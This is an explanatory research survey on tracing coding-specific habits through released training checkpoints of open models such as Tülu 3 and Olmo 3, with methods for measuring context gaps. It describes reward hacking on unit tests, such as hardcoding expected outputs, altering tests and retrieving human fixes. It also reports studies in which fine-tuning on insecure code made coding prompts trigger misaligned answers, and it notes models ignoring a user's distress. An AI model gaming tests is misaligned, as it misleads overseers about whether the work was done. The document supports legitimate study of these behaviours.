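# Tracing coding-context behaviour across released training checkpoints of open models

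## Coding-context behaviour and released checkpoints

Tülu 3 is a family of open language models that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024. Its developers started with the base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which continue a text but do not reliably answer requests. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) describes the three further rounds of training they applied. During this training, the models developed an unplanned tendency to return only code when the prompt contains the words "Write a Python function", without their usual introduction, such as "Sure, here is the code".

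In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) identified the habit. They could measure it at several points in the models' training because the institute had published checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). These checkpoints were saved between stages, which are blocks of training with their own data and objective. A missing introduction does little harm, but the same procedure works for habits that matter more, such as rigging the tests that a program has to pass.

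### Dispositions and abilities

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many prompts. Much of the literature calls this a "propensity". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for systematic tendencies such as biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system tends to do from what it can do, which is a capability. Tülu 3 can clearly write an introductory sentence, so whether it usually does is a matter of disposition.

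The two also behave differently as quantities. In item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve and σ an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

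A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only while θ lies between the limits b₁ and b₂; the factor A scales the peak to 1. Their example is an agent that likes red and must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, the agent can like red much more and still choose correctly. Similarly, bare code suits a user whose script saves the reply straight to a file but serves a beginner badly, so a rate of bare code can be judged good or bad only for a specified situation.

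Checkpoints are hard to compare because training changes ability and disposition together. An early checkpoint that is too weak to pass any test will have a cheating rate of zero, but this is not evidence that it is honest. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies how models learn to cheat on programming tasks, therefore counts confirmed cheats only among solutions that pass the visible tests. This removes the false zero, but a stronger checkpoint passes more tasks, and different ones, so the rates at two checkpoints no longer refer to the same set of problems.

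### What ties a behaviour to code

A coding context is a prompt that asks for code, contains code, or places the model in a programming environment. A disposition is specific to coding contexts if its rate there differs clearly from its rate in matched contexts without code. Without this comparison, a general disposition, such as curtness, could be mistaken for one specific to coding.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a clear example of coding-context behaviour, which researchers produced deliberately by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on data that included insecure code. They gave the model prompts unrelated to programming, such as "hey I feel bored", and compared its answers with and without a coding-related prefix. The three prefixes were a template for the Flask web framework, a "Python programmer" note and a general code template. All three raised the rate of misaligned answers above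 the baseline, and the two templates tended to raise it most. The paper extends the finding to any coding-related context, but three prefixes are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

Four kinds of behaviour are candidates for tracing in models that nobody has tampered with. One is Tülu 3's bare code, a stylistic behaviour that is easy to score because the introduction is either present or missing. However, its known trigger is a particular phrase, which is much narrower than a coding context. Whether "Implement this in Python" has the same effect would need to be measured separately.

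Models also produce code that nobody requested. Murray and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a short text about what to do in different weather (a walk if it is sunny, a book if it rains), and it returned a Python program with a branch for each case. This is a borderline case of coding-context behaviour because writing code is a fault only outside coding contexts, so researchers have to look for it in ordinary conversation. The team ran an automated search for prompts that provoke such faults and judged 47 per cent of 75 search results for the finished Tülu 3 to be unnecessary code, against 32 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and none for GPT-5.1. These figures reflect how readily the search found failures and do not estimate how often a user would meet one, since GPT-5.1 scored zero even though it wrote the weather program.

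Focusing narrowly on the task at the expense of the user's other needs is potentially more serious. In one example from Murray and colleagues, a user submitted code with highly personal comments that hinted at distress, and Google's Gemini 3 kept analysing the code and treated the comments as a distraction. They remark that models commonly become very task-focused in coding contexts. Their examples make this plausible, but xAI's Grok also corrected the grammar of a worrying message and ignored its content when no code was involved, so code may be only one of several cues for the same behaviour.

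The last candidate is gaming tests, a form of reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring procedure without doing the task it was meant to measure. Programmers check code with unit tests, small programs that run a function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected outputs. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) points out that these tests also give a model precise guidance on what will pass. A model can simply write the expected outputs into its program. In larger software-engineering tasks, the scorer applies the model's patch and runs the test suite on the result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists further shortcuts for these tasks, including retrieving the original human fix, reading leaked metadata about it, and altering the tests.

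Failure on a second, hidden set of tests does not prove reward hacking, because an honest program can also be wrong. *Countdown-Code* therefore counts a cheat only after a monitor has read the solution and both sets of tests. Reward hacking also occurs outside coding. Only 100 of the 1,073 tasks in *School of Reward Hacks*, a collection that *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses for evaluation, involve coding. A model's disposition to reward hack is specific to coding only if the model does it more on the coding tasks than on comparable non-coding ones. That comparison is awkward because the two groups need different scoring rules.

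### The usual order of training

Developers of current open models mostly follow the same sequence of training stages. Only the last stage has a reward in the strict sense, but each stage favours some outputs over others.

| Stage | What the model receives | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Very large amounts of text, including web pages, papers and program code | A high probability for the token (word or word fragment) that actually comes next |
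| Midtraining | A shorter run of selected text, often rich in code, mathematics and worked reasoning | The same |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Prompts with example responses | Imitation of the example |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Prompts with two responses, one marked as better | A higher probability for the better response relative to the worse |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Prompts only; the model writes its own answers | Answers that a checking program accepts |

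Pretraining and midtraining produce the base model, and the rest is post-training, but the boundary is not sharp. Olmo 3, a later family from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtrained on 100 billion and then trained on long documents before post-training began. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report deliberately putting instructions and reasoning traces into the midtraining data. Such a base model has already been trained on text that resembles an assistant's work, so some of an assistant's habits could come from midtraining.

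In SFT the example responses come from people or from other models, and the model learns their manner along with their content. DPO works on contrasts. For a prompt x with a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, training maximises the average of

log σ( β log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from the start of the stage, and β a constant that sets how strongly the objective ties the model to that copy. (Tülu 3 used a variant that also divides each term by the length of the response.) Only the difference between the two responses counts, and this lets unplanned lessons in. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated the candidate responses on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. None of these is about introductory sentences, yet if the better-rated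 responses to coding prompts happened to lack them more often, DPO would favour leaving them out.

RLVR trains a model by checking its answers with a program, v, instead of showing it examples. The program gives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise (Tülu 3 used 10 and 0), and training maximises that reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For a mathematics problem, the program may compare the final number with the known solution, and for code it can run unit tests. The reward does not depend directly on anything else in the answer, including its tone and the route to the solution. RLVR is therefore an obvious place to look for the start of test-gaming when tests supply the reward, though *Countdown-Code* does not assume that hacking starts there and also measures it in the base model and after SFT.

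Some researchers use RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. This lets them see what reinforcement learning does to a model without prior imitation and preference training.

### What developers release

How far back an outsider can trace a model's behaviour depends on what the developer has published. Open weights, in the narrow sense, means only the finished model is released. Anyone can download it and measure how it behaves, but outsiders can't examine the earlier stages of its training. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no released base model to compare it with, according to Ettinger and colleagues.

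Released stage checkpoints add a copy of the model from the end of each training stage. The institute published Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the Llama 3.1 base models are also available. A researcher can run the same test on all of them to find between which two stages a behaviour changed. Olmo 3 has several branches trained from one base model, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 of its checkpoints at the 7-billion size, some trained to reason at length, some to answer directly and some with RL-Zero. That study measures the variety of a model's answers and does not directly address coding habits, but it illustrates how many comparisons are possible when many checkpoints are released.

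Step checkpoints are saved during a training stage, so they can show changes that are not visible from the checkpoints at either end. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses them to track a disposition unrelated to coding, the tendency to pursue intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, that would serve almost any goal. Olmo 3 showed this tendency on 25 per cent of 76 tasks after SFT and 38 per cent after DPO. During RLVR the rate rose to 46 per cent at step 200, then fell, ending below the SFT figure in the finished model. The endpoints alone would suggest a steady decline during RLVR. The rise from 38 to 46 per cent amounts to six tasks, so the early peak may be partly noise, but the later fall is much larger.

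A full release includes the training data and code, so a researcher can search the data for the pattern behind a habit, remove it and train the model again. Olmo 3 allows this from pretraining onwards. Tülu 3 allows it only for post-training, so a habit already present in Llama 3.1 could be detected but not traced to its source.

Even developers who release a lot of material choose which checkpoints to publish. Lambert and colleagues trained the SFT models several times with different random seeds and kept the best run for each size. During RLVR, they examined checkpoints every 40 to 100 steps and published the one that scored best on their development tests, so the checkpoint that outsiders call final came from before the end of the run.

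### When a habit appears, and what caused it

Two questions run through all work of this kind. When does a coding-specific disposition appear, and what caused it?

The first is easier because it repeats the same measurement on a series of models that already exist. The results can only place a change between two released checkpoints, and they cover only visible behaviour. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) illustrates the second limit, though it does not study coding habits. In OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, failures to recall information from the prompt fell from 194 in 400 for the base model to 58 after SFT, then barely changed. The paper does not claim that SFT created the underlying representation, which may already have existed in the base model without being used to answer.

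The second question is harder because a training stage usually changes several things at once. When Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned the model to answer directly, they added new tasks, removed the reasoning traces and took the example responses from different teacher models. Any of these changes might explain a new behaviour, alone or together with something left over from an earlier stage. Researchers who download the checkpoints afterwards did not control these changes, so their studies are observational, like a comparison of patients whose doctors had already chosen the treatment. *Decodable In-Context State* calls its own comparisons of public checkpoints "observational contrasts".

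In an experiment, the researcher controls the training and varies one part while holding the rest as constant as possible. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) does this for value preferences, another topic outside coding. It tests SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), and SFT followed by both in either order. It uses several sequences because a single one cannot separate the effect of a stage from what the model inherited from earlier stages.

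Murray and colleagues' study seems to be the only published work so far that tracks coding-context behaviour across released checkpoints, and it covers three checkpoints per model size. Findings on other dispositions can show what the method detects, but they are not evidence about coding-context behaviour.

Researchers rely on other people's checkpoints largely because training is expensive. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. Few outside groups could repeat that run with one thing changed. A single stage can be much cheaper. For example, SFT for the smallest Tülu 3 model took six hours on 32 processors.

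## What each stage changes in the open pipelines

The Allen Institute has published training stages for Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, but it rewarded only Olmo 3 for passing programming tests. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning covered mathematics and precise instruction-following, such as keeping to a word limit. Lambert and colleagues released one dataset for each of two mathematics benchmarks, one for instructions and a mixture of the three, but none for code. OLMo 2's reinforcement learning seems to have left out code too, since Ettinger and colleagues describe code and general chat as additions to what it had covered.

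Rewards for passing tests cannot explain any change in Tülu 3's coding habits between its DPO checkpoint and its final model, because that stage of training did not use them. Training on mathematics or word limits might still affect how the model writes code, since the same weights produce all of its answers.

### Where the code is

Most other stages contain some code. The percentages below refer to tokens for the base model and to prompts or examples for post-training.

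| Stage | Code in the training data | Source of the text or responses | Objective | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT | Synthetic Python exercises within a general mixture | Public datasets and newly generated examples | Imitation | 8B, 70B, 405B |
| Tülu 3 DPO | No separate code set; general pairs reuse SFT prompts | Tülu 3's SFT model and other models | Preference | 8B, 70B, 405B |
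| Tülu 3 RLVR | None | The model itself | Correct mathematics and obeyed instructions | 8B, 70B, 405B |
| OLMo 2 midtraining | Mathematics was the main target | Mostly existing and synthetic text | Next token | Base models |
| OLMo 2 RLVR | None | The model itself | Checkable answers, chiefly in mathematics | Final models |
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 409 billion tokens from GitHub (7%) | Existing text | Next token | 7B, 32B |
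| Olmo 3 midtraining | 20 billion tokens (20%), half of it rewritten Python, plus reasoning about code | Existing code and several language models | Next token | 7B, 32B |
| Olmo 3 Think-SFT | 669,354 examples (30%) | Mostly QwQ-32B | Imitation | 7B, 32B |
| Olmo 3 Think-DPO | 23,384 prompts (12%) | Qwen3 32B preferred, Qwen3 0.6B rejected | Preference | 7B, 32B |
| Olmo 3 Think-RL | 23,110 prompts (22%) | The model itself | Passed tests, among other rewards | 7B, 32B |
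| Olmo 3 Instruct-SFT | 328,614 prompts (15%) | Probably GPT-4.1 for the largest code set | Imitation | 7B; 32B as version 3.1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct-DPO | 41,647 prompts (16%) | Qwen3 pairs and pairs judged by GPT-4.1 | Preference | 7B; 32B as version 3.1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct-RL | 20,000 prompts (12%) | The model itself | Passed tests, among other rewards | 7B; 32B as version 3.1 |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | All of the Code run, part of the Mix run, none of the Math run | The model itself | Depends on the run | 7B |

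The share of code in the training data is a poor predictor of its effect. When Ettinger and colleagues gave coding prompts more weight in the preference data for Instruct, the model's scores on coding benchmarks fell. The dataset labels also miss some code-like material. Instruct-SFT includes 227,579 examples of tool use, which teach the model to call outside programs such as a search engine. The developers wrote these calls as Python-style code blocks, so the model could learn habits for code-shaped output from data that isn't labelled as coding.

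The source of the responses matters for this kind of study because it differs between coding and other prompts. In Think-SFT, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote most of the coding responses, while DeepSeek's R1 wrote the responses for chat and safety. If QwQ is more focused on the task than R1, Olmo 3 could learn to be more focused when it sees code only because a different model wrote those responses. Mathematics is a better comparison than chat for this stage, since QwQ also wrote most of the mathematics responses.

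In Think-DPO, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred response for every prompt, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected response. Ettinger and colleagues call this approach delta learning. It is based on the idea that the gap in quality between two responses matters more than the quality of either.

The paired responses also differ in length, because larger models tend to write longer answers, and DPO can teach that difference. In a fifth of the unfiltered Qwen3 pairs, the preferred response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. The developers wanted Instruct to give concise answers, so they limited the difference to 100 tokens, but only in the chat and multi-turn data, and the coding pairs kept any length bias they had. Instruct-DPO might therefore become brief in conversation but stay wordy around code. Comparing it with Instruct-SFT would show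 whether it does.

### What the base model has already seen

Olmo 3's midtraining data include 1.1 billion tokens from Tülu 3's SFT examples, including some that the Tülu team had created but filtered out. Another 5 billion tokens come from Flan, an older collection of instructions, and reasoning traces make up about 8 per cent of the mixture. The next stage, which trains the model on long documents, draws two-thirds of its tokens from the midtraining mixture, so it repeats some of this material.

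Tülu 3 may have learned from its SFT examples to leave out the introduction to a Python function. The Olmo 3 base model was trained on many of the same examples, but they make up only about 1 per cent of its midtraining data, so it may not have learned to do the same.

Midtraining also changes the kind of code in the training data. The developers split half of the GitHub documents into a beginning, middle and end and trained the model to fill in the middle. Another 10 billion tokens are Python that a language model rewrote, first for style and then to improve the program. GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 459 million tokens of reasoning about programming, for tasks that include recovering from errors, judging code quality and walking through unit tests. The base model has therefore already been trained on examples of an assistant reasoning about unit tests before any reward depends on passing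 one.

Midtraining can directly affect a base model's output, as an experiment with chat formatting shows. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's turn from the assistant's. When Ettinger and colleagues left these markers in the Tülu 3 examples used for midtraining, the base model reproduced them in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, largely because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. The developers then removed the markers and separated the turns with blank lines. The experiment concerned mathematics and formatting, but it is a good reason to test the base model before attributing a coding habit to post-training.

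### How the code reward works

In *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, published on the day of the release, the Allen Institute researcher who led the coding work explains how the team prepared its problems and tests. Ettinger and colleagues describe the training that used them. For most of the source collections, the procedure ran as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrites a coding problem so that it clearly specifies the function to write. It also writes a Python solution and a list of test cases.
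2. The team runs the tests on that solution. If fewer than 80 per cent pass, they discard the problem. Otherwise they keep it and delete the failing tests.
3. For the 7B Think model, the DPO checkpoint tries each problem eight times. The team removes problems that it solves six or more times and keeps those that it never solves.
4. During training, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a cloud service runs the programs against the tests.
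5. The verifier scores each answer. The team tried two rules: the share of tests passed, and 1 for passing them all with 0 for anything less.
6. Training makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The first two steps can't catch every error because GPT-4.1 writes both the solution and the tests. If it misreads a problem the same way both times, a wrong program will pass the tests. The team directly used the tests that came with two collections, KlearReasoner-Code and SYNTHETIC-2, which supply 11,040 of the 23,110 coding prompts for Think. All 20,000 coding prompts for Instruct come from AceCoder, which went through the GPT-4.1 procedure, so Instruct depends more heavily on generated tests.

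The choice in step 5 affects how much reward a model can get from test-gaming. If a problem has ten tests and the model writes the expected outputs for three of them into its program, it gets 0.3 under the first rule and nothing under the second. Partial credit can encourage honest programs that are nearly right, but it also rewards partial cheating. Anyone studying test-gaming in these models would need to establish which rule the run used.

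For step 6, Ettinger and colleagues define the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

where rᵢ is its score and G the number of answers in the group. If one of four answers passes every test and the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The successful answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25. If all four fail, every advantage is zero, and the algorithm drops the group because there is nothing to learn from it.

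The advantage applies to every token in an answer, including comments, explanations and any introductory sentence. If answers without an introduction happened to pass more often, perhaps because they left more room for reasoning within the length limit, training would favour leaving it out, even though the tests don't check for one. Olmo 3's training also omits Tülu 3's penalty for drifting from the starting model, so such incidental habits can change more easily.

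Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen something the model already does at least occasionally. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* reports running into this limit when trying to raise scores on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark whose tests penalise slow programs. Reading the model's answers showed that it was learning brute-force solutions, which try every possibility, and rarely found faster methods. The generated tests used short inputs, so slow programs could pass them.

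The researcher then tried SYNTHETIC-2, whose tests come from programming competitions and can run to hundreds of megabytes. Neither that nor training on LiveCodeBench itself, as a check, solved the problem. Training the model to imitate QwQ's answers first helped a great deal. Weak tests probably allowed the brute-force habit to persist, but the model also lacked better methods to reinforce. This is one person's reading of development runs, without counts, so it can't establish how common the habit is in the released models. It is still a reason to look for shortcuts in the SFT and DPO checkpoints, with many samples per problem, because reinforcement learning could amplify even a rare one.

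This stage also rewards more than code. In both Think and Instruct, the same run rewards the model for correct mathematics and for following constraints, and a Qwen3 model judges the quality of chat answers. A change in how the final model talks about code could come from the chat judge's scores even if the test rewards had no effect on it. The RL-Zero Code run avoids this problem because it uses only coding prompts.

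### Which checkpoint comes from which

The names of the Olmo 3 models suggest that Think and Instruct separate at the base model, but they separate one stage later:

- Base → Think-SFT → Think-DPO → Think-RL
- Think-SFT → Instruct-SFT → Instruct-DPO → Instruct-RL
- Base → RL-Zero

A comparison of the base model with Instruct-SFT therefore covers two rounds of imitation, each with more than two million examples. The first round taught the model to reason at length and the second to answer directly. Ettinger and colleagues found no remnants of the reasoning traces in Instruct-SFT's answers, but the first round had a lasting effect. In a test on an intermediate 7B version, it raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8, with gains on all three coding benchmarks. If abilities carry over, habits could too, so the right checkpoint to compare Instruct-SFT with is its predecessor, Think-SFT.

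RL-Zero starts from the base model, but the material in midtraining affects what reinforcement learning can do. When the developers applied RL-Zero with mathematics problems to two early midtrained models, the one with too little reasoning data did not develop longer answers. RL-Zero also uses its own simple prompts, because the standard chat format worked badly on a model whose training had included very little of it. A researcher who gives the same chat prompt to RL-Zero and Instruct may partly measure how much each model was trained on that format.

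Some checkpoints are averages of several models. Think-SFT combines the weights of two models trained at different learning rates. The midtrained 32B base model averages two runs with different random seeds, and its long-document version averages the last three checkpoints of a single run. The midtrained 7B model comes from one run because the developers saw no similar gain from merging at that size. Since a merged model doesn't correspond to any step of training, averaging may explain a difference in behaviour between a stage's last step checkpoint and its published final model.

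The way developers select models also contributes to differences between published stages. The Olmo 3 team used both benchmark scores and informal conversations with the candidates, which they call "vibe tests". For Instruct, they applied reinforcement learning to two DPO candidates, one with the best scores and one that made a better impression in conversation, then chose the final model based on scores, length and another vibe test. A model's manner as well as its ability can affect the results of these tests, so some of the change between published stages may reflect the developers' preferences. A researcher should also confirm which DPO candidate the final model was trained from before subtracting the DPO model's rate from the final model's.

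Comparing the two sizes does not isolate the effect of scale either. The 7B model was pretrained on about 5.9 trillion tokens and the 32B model on 5.5 trillion, but the 32B model had twice as much training on long documents. For Think-SFT, the developers removed some additional examples before training the 32B model, including responses in which the model claimed another identity. For reinforcement learning, they filtered the 32B model's problems by how difficult they were for the 7B model. RL-Zero exists only at 7B. Its Math and Code runs have a second version, labelled 3.1, so the version number needs recording along with the name.

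At 32B, the label 3.1 can instead mean a longer run of the same training stage. Olmo 3 Think 32B is the model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. The developers then continued the run, with more passes through the same data, and released the model at 2,300 steps as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. These two models differ far less in their training than models from consecutive stages do, so comparing them is an unusually direct way to see how more reinforcement learning changes a coding habit. Because the run mixes several kinds of reward, a change would not show that the coding tests caused it.

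Ettinger and colleagues state that they release all intermediate checkpoints from base-model training and the final checkpoint of each stage. Some step checkpoints from reinforcement learning are also available, as the study of instrumental convergence described earlier shows. For coding habits, the most useful checkpoints would come from the RL-Zero Code run, which uses only the code reward.

### Other open families

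Three fully open model families from outside the Allen Institute offer checkpoints from several points in base-model training. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated Stanford's Marin, the Swiss model Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2 at successive phases of that training. For the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2, they report scores after pretraining and after each of four later stages.

These families could show whether a pattern in Olmo 3 also occurs when another team chooses the data. But they share a problem with Olmo 3, which is that coding ability also changes between checkpoints. Marin's 8B model scored 8.0 on the combined coding benchmarks after 11.1 trillion tokens and 20.8 after 12.4 trillion, much as the 7B Olmo 3 rose from 19.8 to 31.9 during midtraining. The published files can also change. LLM360 uploaded an updated K2-V2 pretraining checkpoint in January 2026, so two studies of the same stage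 may have tested different weights.

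## How to measure a coding-specific disposition at every checkpoint

To follow a disposition through training, researchers have to give the same test to models that differ in skill, in the length of their answers and in whether they follow instructions at all. For a coding-specific disposition, the quantity to follow is the context gap, which is the rate of the behaviour in coding contexts minus its rate in matched contexts without code. Measuring it takes five steps:

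1. Choose one behaviour and fix the rule for scoring it.
2. Write prompts in matched pairs, one with a coding context and one without.
3. Sample several answers to every prompt from every checkpoint, with the same settings.
4. Score the answers without knowing which checkpoint wrote them.
5. Subtract the plain rate from the coding rate at each checkpoint, and compare the gaps.

Measuring a habit with the prompts that first revealed it will probably overstate it, so researchers should use new prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures how fine-tuning shifts traits such as a model's acceptance of human oversight. A trial run over seven traits showed the clearest shifts in two, so Kaplan wrote new questions for those two and reported results only from the new questions.

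The pairs in step 2 need a behaviour that can occur on both sides. These invented examples show what that could look like:

| Behaviour | Coding prompt | Matched plain prompt | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing introduction | "Write a Python function that reverses a list" | "Write a limerick about a lighthouse" | The answer opens with the requested item |
| Narrow focus on the task | A program to debug, with a distressed remark in a comment | An essay to correct, with the same remark in the margin | The answer ignores the remark |
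| Gaming the check | A function to write, with its tests visible | A table to calculate, with the expected totals visible | The answer copies the expected results instead of working them out |

Unrequested code doesn't fit this scheme, so a researcher would simply track its rate on the plain side.

Another way to make a pair is to keep the question and put a coding cue around it. This holds the task constant but produces odd prompts that few users would write. Changing the task gives natural prompts but compares different tasks, so a gap that appears with both methods is more convincing. (Murray and colleagues' measure for Tülu 3 also works by transforming prompts.)

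Step 3 can follow *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, which drew 16 answers per prompt from every Olmo 3 checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. The paper used 0.6 throughout, although the recommended value for the base model is 1.0, so that differences between checkpoints could not come from the setting. A second run at each model's recommended temperature would show whether the result also holds for the models as people use them.

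### A worked example

Let C₁ and C₂ be the rates in coding contexts before and after a training stage, and P₁ and P₂ the rates in plain contexts. The change in the context gap is

ΔG = (C₂ − C₁) − (P₂ − P₁)

Suppose a researcher tests 400 independent prompts in each of the four cells. All of the figures below are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding prompts | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
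| Plain prompts | 10% | 22% | +12 points |
| Context gap | 10 points | 13 points | +3 points |

The behaviour rose by 15 points on coding prompts and 12 points on prompts without code, so the gap grew by only 3 points. Someone who tested only coding prompts might mistake the whole 15-point rise for a coding habit.

Even those 3 points could be noise. A rate p measured on n independent prompts has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of the four cells add up:

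SE = √[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 400] ≈ 0.040

The standard error of ΔG is therefore about 4 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval from roughly −5 to +11. The gap could have shrunk, stayed the same or grown a lot. The rise in the coding rate alone has a standard error of about 3 points, so that rise is clearly real. Reducing the standard error of ΔG to 1.5 points, half of the estimated change, would take about 2,900 prompts per cell.

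Whether the gap grows or shrinks also depends on the scale. The odds of a behaviour with rate p are p/(1 − p), and statisticians often compare rates by the logarithm of the odds because a move from 1 to 2 per cent is in some ways a bigger change than one from 50 to 51. In the example, the odds rise by a factor of 2.15 in coding contexts and 2.54 in plain ones, so the gap shrinks by 0.16 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.26.

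Percentage points are better for estimating how many more coding users will meet the behaviour. Log-odds are more useful when one rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent and can't fall or rise much further. A researcher should choose the scale in advance and publish all four rates so that others can calculate the result on the other scale. If the sign of the change in the gap depends on the scale, as it does here, the data do not support a claim that the behaviour became more specific to coding. Even a clear change in the gap would not show which part of the training produced it.

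### Why the prompts need coding cues

Ordinary test questions can completely miss a coding-specific disposition. The clearest demonstration is the main experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, which fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The experiment varied the share of insecure code from 0 to 100 per cent and trained three models per mixture, each with a different random seed.

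Each model then answered eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It answered each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, both with and without a system prompt. The system prompt was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were misaligned, for example because they endorsed harm to people.

| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, with the coding prompt |
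|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The context gap is at least 21 points in every row. Tested on only the ordinary questions, all of these models would have looked nearly harmless.

A later training stage can also hide such a gap without fully closing it. The same researchers took GPT-4o models fine-tuned entirely on insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Misaligned answers to the plain questions almost disappeared, but the rate with the coding prompt was still 0.41 per cent. That is only about ten answers in 2,400, so it is weak evidence of a lasting danger. For a checkpoint study, though, it means that a near-zero rate on plain questions after a training stage doesn't show what happened in coding contexts.

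The coding prompt also imposes a rigid format, so some of the gap might appear with any template. The format probably isn't the whole explanation, since the study's "Python programmer" note also raised the rate without imposing one. A study of released checkpoints could test the effect of format by adding a third version of each prompt that asks for an equally rigid format without code, such as a form letter.

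The plain prompts also need to cover a variety of topics, because if they all shared one, a trigger specific to that topic could distort the gap. Another experiment in *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4o on poisonous recipes for fish dishes and safe recipes for everything else. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave misaligned answers to 8.7 per cent of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip and to none of the matched prompts about a road trip.

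### Getting answers from a base model

A base model given only a question may write more questions instead of answering. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, which compares the wording and layout of answers across the stages of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. They used few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples before the real question so that the most natural continuation is another answer.

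The prompt for each base model contained three demonstrations, in one of two versions. The "form" version kept formatting such as lists and bold asterisks, and the "pure" version removed it but kept the content. In one demonstration, the task is to give a film title and its literal opposite, and the answer is "Fast and Furious" and "Slow and Calm", with or without bold labels.

Removing the marks greatly changed how often the models gave a usable answer. The researchers discarded answers that were irrelevant, incomplete or mixed with stray text. They discarded 23.9 per cent of the Olmo 3 base model's answers in the pure condition and 9.0 per cent in the form condition. For Llama 3.1, they discarded 17.7 and 9.0 per cent. They discarded less than 2 per cent for the final Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, which needed no demonstrations.

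Demonstrations can create the behaviour a study is trying to measure. A base model continues patterns, so if all three coding demonstrations return a function with no introduction, it will probably leave out the introduction too, and if they begin with "Sure, here is the code", it will probably copy that. Either way, the score reflects the examples at least as much as the model's training. Removing formatting marks doesn't solve this, because an introduction is part of the content.

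A better approach is to use two sets of demonstrations with the same mixture of coding and plain tasks, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. If the base model's rate is 5 per cent with one set and 90 per cent with the other, it has no single rate to compare with the next stage's. If the context gap is similar with both sets, the demonstrations are less likely to be its cause.

It would also help to give the SFT checkpoint the same demonstrations. The base and SFT models can then be compared on identical input, and testing the SFT model with and without demonstrations shows how much the demonstrations change its behaviour. Qiu and colleagues were more cautious. They treated the base models as a reference point and restricted their main comparison to SFT, DPO and RLVR. That is a sensible default for coding habits too, unless the base model's rate stays similar under different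 demonstrations.

### Templates and reasoning settings

Post-trained models take input in a chat template, which wraps the user's message in turn markers, while base models often do not. Comparing models on their usual inputs therefore changes both the weights and the template.

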